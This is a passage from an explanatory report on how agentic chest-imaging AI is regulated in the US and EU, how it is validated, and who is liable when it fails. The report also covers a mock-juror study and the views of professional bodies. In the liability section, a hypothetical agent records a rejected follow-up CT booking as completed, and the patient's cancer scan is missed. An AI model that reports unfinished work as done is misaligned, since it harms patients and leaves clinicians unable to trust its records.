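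A breakthrough designation can cover much less than the product does. Aidoc is developing its tool to cover more than 100 findings, but the designation covers four (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's own announcement, its software is investigational and not cleared, and only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation.

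FDA has cleared products with related technology for narrower uses. In September 2026, it cleared a chest X-ray program from DeepHealth that runs on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). The program detects and locates suspected abnormalities but doesn't write the report. Outside radiology, FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to handle the conversation, but its medical decisions follow a fixed protocol. This division may make it the more useful precedent for agents.

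### European classes, duties and dates

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of rising risk. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A lung-screening agent would be at least IIa, and its manufacturer could have trouble arguing against a higher class. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess products in class IIa or above before sale. Hospitals can build devices for their own use without a notified body, but only if, among other conditions, no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

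The AI Act adds a second layer. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs a notified body's assessment, so the agent would qualify. Two of its duties matter especially for agents:

- **Human oversight.** The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it.
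- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically, and both provider and hospital must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a missed follow-up. If the three-month scan never happens and the patient returns a year later, the hospital could have deleted the logs without breaching the Act, although national rules on medical records may require it to keep them longer.

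The Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the date to August 2, 2028. Systems already on sale by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, and replacing an agent's language model could easily count as such a change. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties wouldn't apply directly. Manufacturers therefore face some uncertainty about both the content of the Act's rules and their date, but the Medical Device Regulation already applies in full.

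### Validating a system that keeps changing

Regulators usually rely on tests of one fixed version of a system. This works fairly well for a nodule detector, which produces the same marks each time it is given the same scan. An agent's maker may change its prompts, its search method or the logic that connects its steps, and the company that supplies the language model may update the model without being asked. Three versions of the model and two versions of each of four tools give 3 × 2⁴ = 48 possible combinations. Even a single combination can take different steps on the same case from one run to the next.

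Retesting after every change takes a lot of work. If the old version makes a serious error in 5% of cases and the new one in 7%, a developer needs about 2,200 cases for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same cases can lower the number, but someone still has to establish the right answer for each case. Drafted reports take more work to check because every finding also has a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing each finding separately would be "infeasible".

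**Freezing the workflow** is the simplest answer. The manufacturer fixes the model, the tools and perhaps the order of steps, then tests that version. But the model's provider may withdraw it, and a frozen agent still encounters new scanners and different patients. If the order of steps is also fixed, the agent can no longer search elsewhere when the first archive returns nothing, and this ability to adapt was much of the reason for using an agent.

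**Bounded updates** let the product change within limits that the regulator has approved. In the US, the manufacturer uses a predetermined change control plan to describe the planned changes, how it will test them and what effect they could have. Changes within the plan need no new submission. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that the provider set out in advance. Of the 86 AI devices that FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 12 had records that referred to such plans, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

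These plans suit a detector that will be retrained on more scans of the same kind. They suit a new language model from another company less well, because nobody can describe its behaviour before it exists. FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and assess such updates, and has suggested a voluntary confidential file in which model companies would share technical details. It acknowledges that those companies have little incentive to do so. Lenz (2026) argues in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA hasn't explained how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a product with such varied outputs, and that without this definition manufacturers have no standard to retest against.

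**Staged autonomy** is an idea borrowed from medical training. The FDA's paper describes tests of knowledge and safety, followed by clinical checks that range from using stored cases and running the agent without its output affecting care to prospective studies. Fan and colleagues also propose a staged path into clinical use. The weak point is the step from supervised to unsupervised work. If radiologists corrected the agent's mistakes during the supervised stage, good results may reflect their corrections. The comparison with trainees is also limited because a model update can replace the agent that passed.

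**Continuous monitoring** would mean collecting some of the evidence after a system is on sale. FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at authorisation in return for repeated benchmarking, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. Innolitics, a firm paid to help companies through FDA review, argues that this would give FDA more evidence at lower cost. Lenz notes that FDA's device centre has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the new controls might require new legal powers. Patients would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a missed nodule may not be discovered for a year.

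FDA's refusal of the exemption petition in April is hard to reconcile with its question in August unless monitoring would supplement a lighter review, not replace it. For the lung-screening agent, the most practical arrangement is probably to fix the versions of the model and tools, retest each planned change on a standing set of cases, and keep requiring a person to approve bookings. Monitoring would still be necessary because these measures don't control changes in the hospital.

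### Who is liable for a missed follow-up

Authorisation doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong. In the US, 510(k) clearance generally doesn't protect a manufacturer from injury claims under state law.

Suppose the agent's draft correctly recommends a CT in three months, and the radiologist signs it. The RIS rejects the agent's booking request, but the agent records the scan as booked and nobody notices. The patient returns after 11 months with lung cancer. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that someone owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused harm as a result.

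| Party | Argument for liability | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Relied on the agent's note and didn't confirm the booking | Read the scan correctly and reported the right advice |
| Hospital | Gave the task to an agent without checking for overdue scans | Bought a suitable product and followed its instructions |
| Agent developer | Sold a product that reports rejected bookings as complete | The hospital's system returned a misleading message |
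| Detector developer | None obvious, since the detector found the nodule | The product worked as intended |

The hospital and the agent developer seem most exposed to liability in this case. The hospital chose the arrangement and could have run a simple comparison of recommendations with completed scans. It may also be liable for its employees' negligence. The doctor who ordered the scan might share responsibility, since the report recommended a follow-up that never happened.

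If the agent had missed last year's scan and the draft had recommended follow-up in six months, the radiologist would be in a weaker legal position, having signed a wrong recommendation when they could have checked the patient's list of examinations. If the detector had missed the nodule, both its developer and the radiologist, who had the images, could face claims.

Causation may be the hardest part for the patient to prove. If the nodule's volume doubles every 250 days, a 7 mm nodule would measure about 7.6 mm at three months and 9.5 mm at 11 months. Both sizes are under 1 cm, which puts them in the smallest size category for lung tumours. The patient would need evidence that the cancer spread during the delay, or that an earlier operation would have gone better.

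The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, will make claims against developers easier. It defines software as a product, makes component manufacturers potentially liable, and covers defects caused by later updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A hospital that substantially modifies an agent may count as its manufacturer. US courts have been less consistent about whether software is a product, and contracts between hospitals and suppliers often determine who ultimately pays.

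### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with AI

Juries may also judge a radiologist differently depending on what the AI found. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a written case about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or lung cancer (682). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

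| Share who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share of participants who sided against the radiologist was higher when the radiologist disagreed with a correct AI than when the AI made the same mistake, by 22.9 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 15.2 in the cancer case. An AI that made the same mistake gave the radiologist little protection compared with using no AI. Telling some participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient, most clearly in the brain-bleed case. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to know how many of the AI's alarms are false.

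Radiologists who know of this result might follow AI advice they believe is wrong to avoid a lawsuit, although the experiment didn't measure that. Its participants read a short summary, without witnesses, cross-examination or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts.

The study shows even less about agents. The AI in the vignettes gave one answer about one image, and the radiologist either agreed or didn't. In the missed-booking case, the radiologist and the agent agreed about the nodule, but the failure came in a step the radiologist may never have seen. Participants also judged only the radiologist, so the study can't show how jurors would divide blame between the radiologist and a hospital or developer. A more relevant experiment would let participants assign shares of fault and would vary whether the agent's log showed the error before the radiologist signed.

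### What the professional bodies want

The main professional bodies want regulators to keep checking products before sale and hospitals to test them again on site. In its response to the exemption petition, RSNA objected that new products, including ones with novel designs, could have reached patients without FDA review. It added that prospective trials are scarce and that developers have trained most imaging models on stored data alone. The American College of Radiology (ACR) also urged FDA to ensure safety and effectiveness when considering the petition.

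In a separate letter, the American College of Radiology (ACR) points out that FDA's authority extends to only a subset of clinical AI. This matters for agents because a booking tool, for example, may not need authorisation. In comments on real-world performance, ACR stresses local acceptance testing and governance. It also promotes its own programmes to support them, so it has an interest in their adoption.

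The European Society of Radiology's *Guiding AI in Radiology* (2025) covers how to put the AI Act into practice, including human oversight, hospitals' duties and monitoring after sale. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment Fundamentals for Medical Imaging* (2024) recommends that departments arrange governance before they install a product and keep monitoring it afterwards. Both documents mainly concern tools with a defined output. A department that applied their advice to an agent would have to test its searches, bookings and failed tool calls as well as its findings. Many departments that are short of radiologists will struggle to staff this testing.
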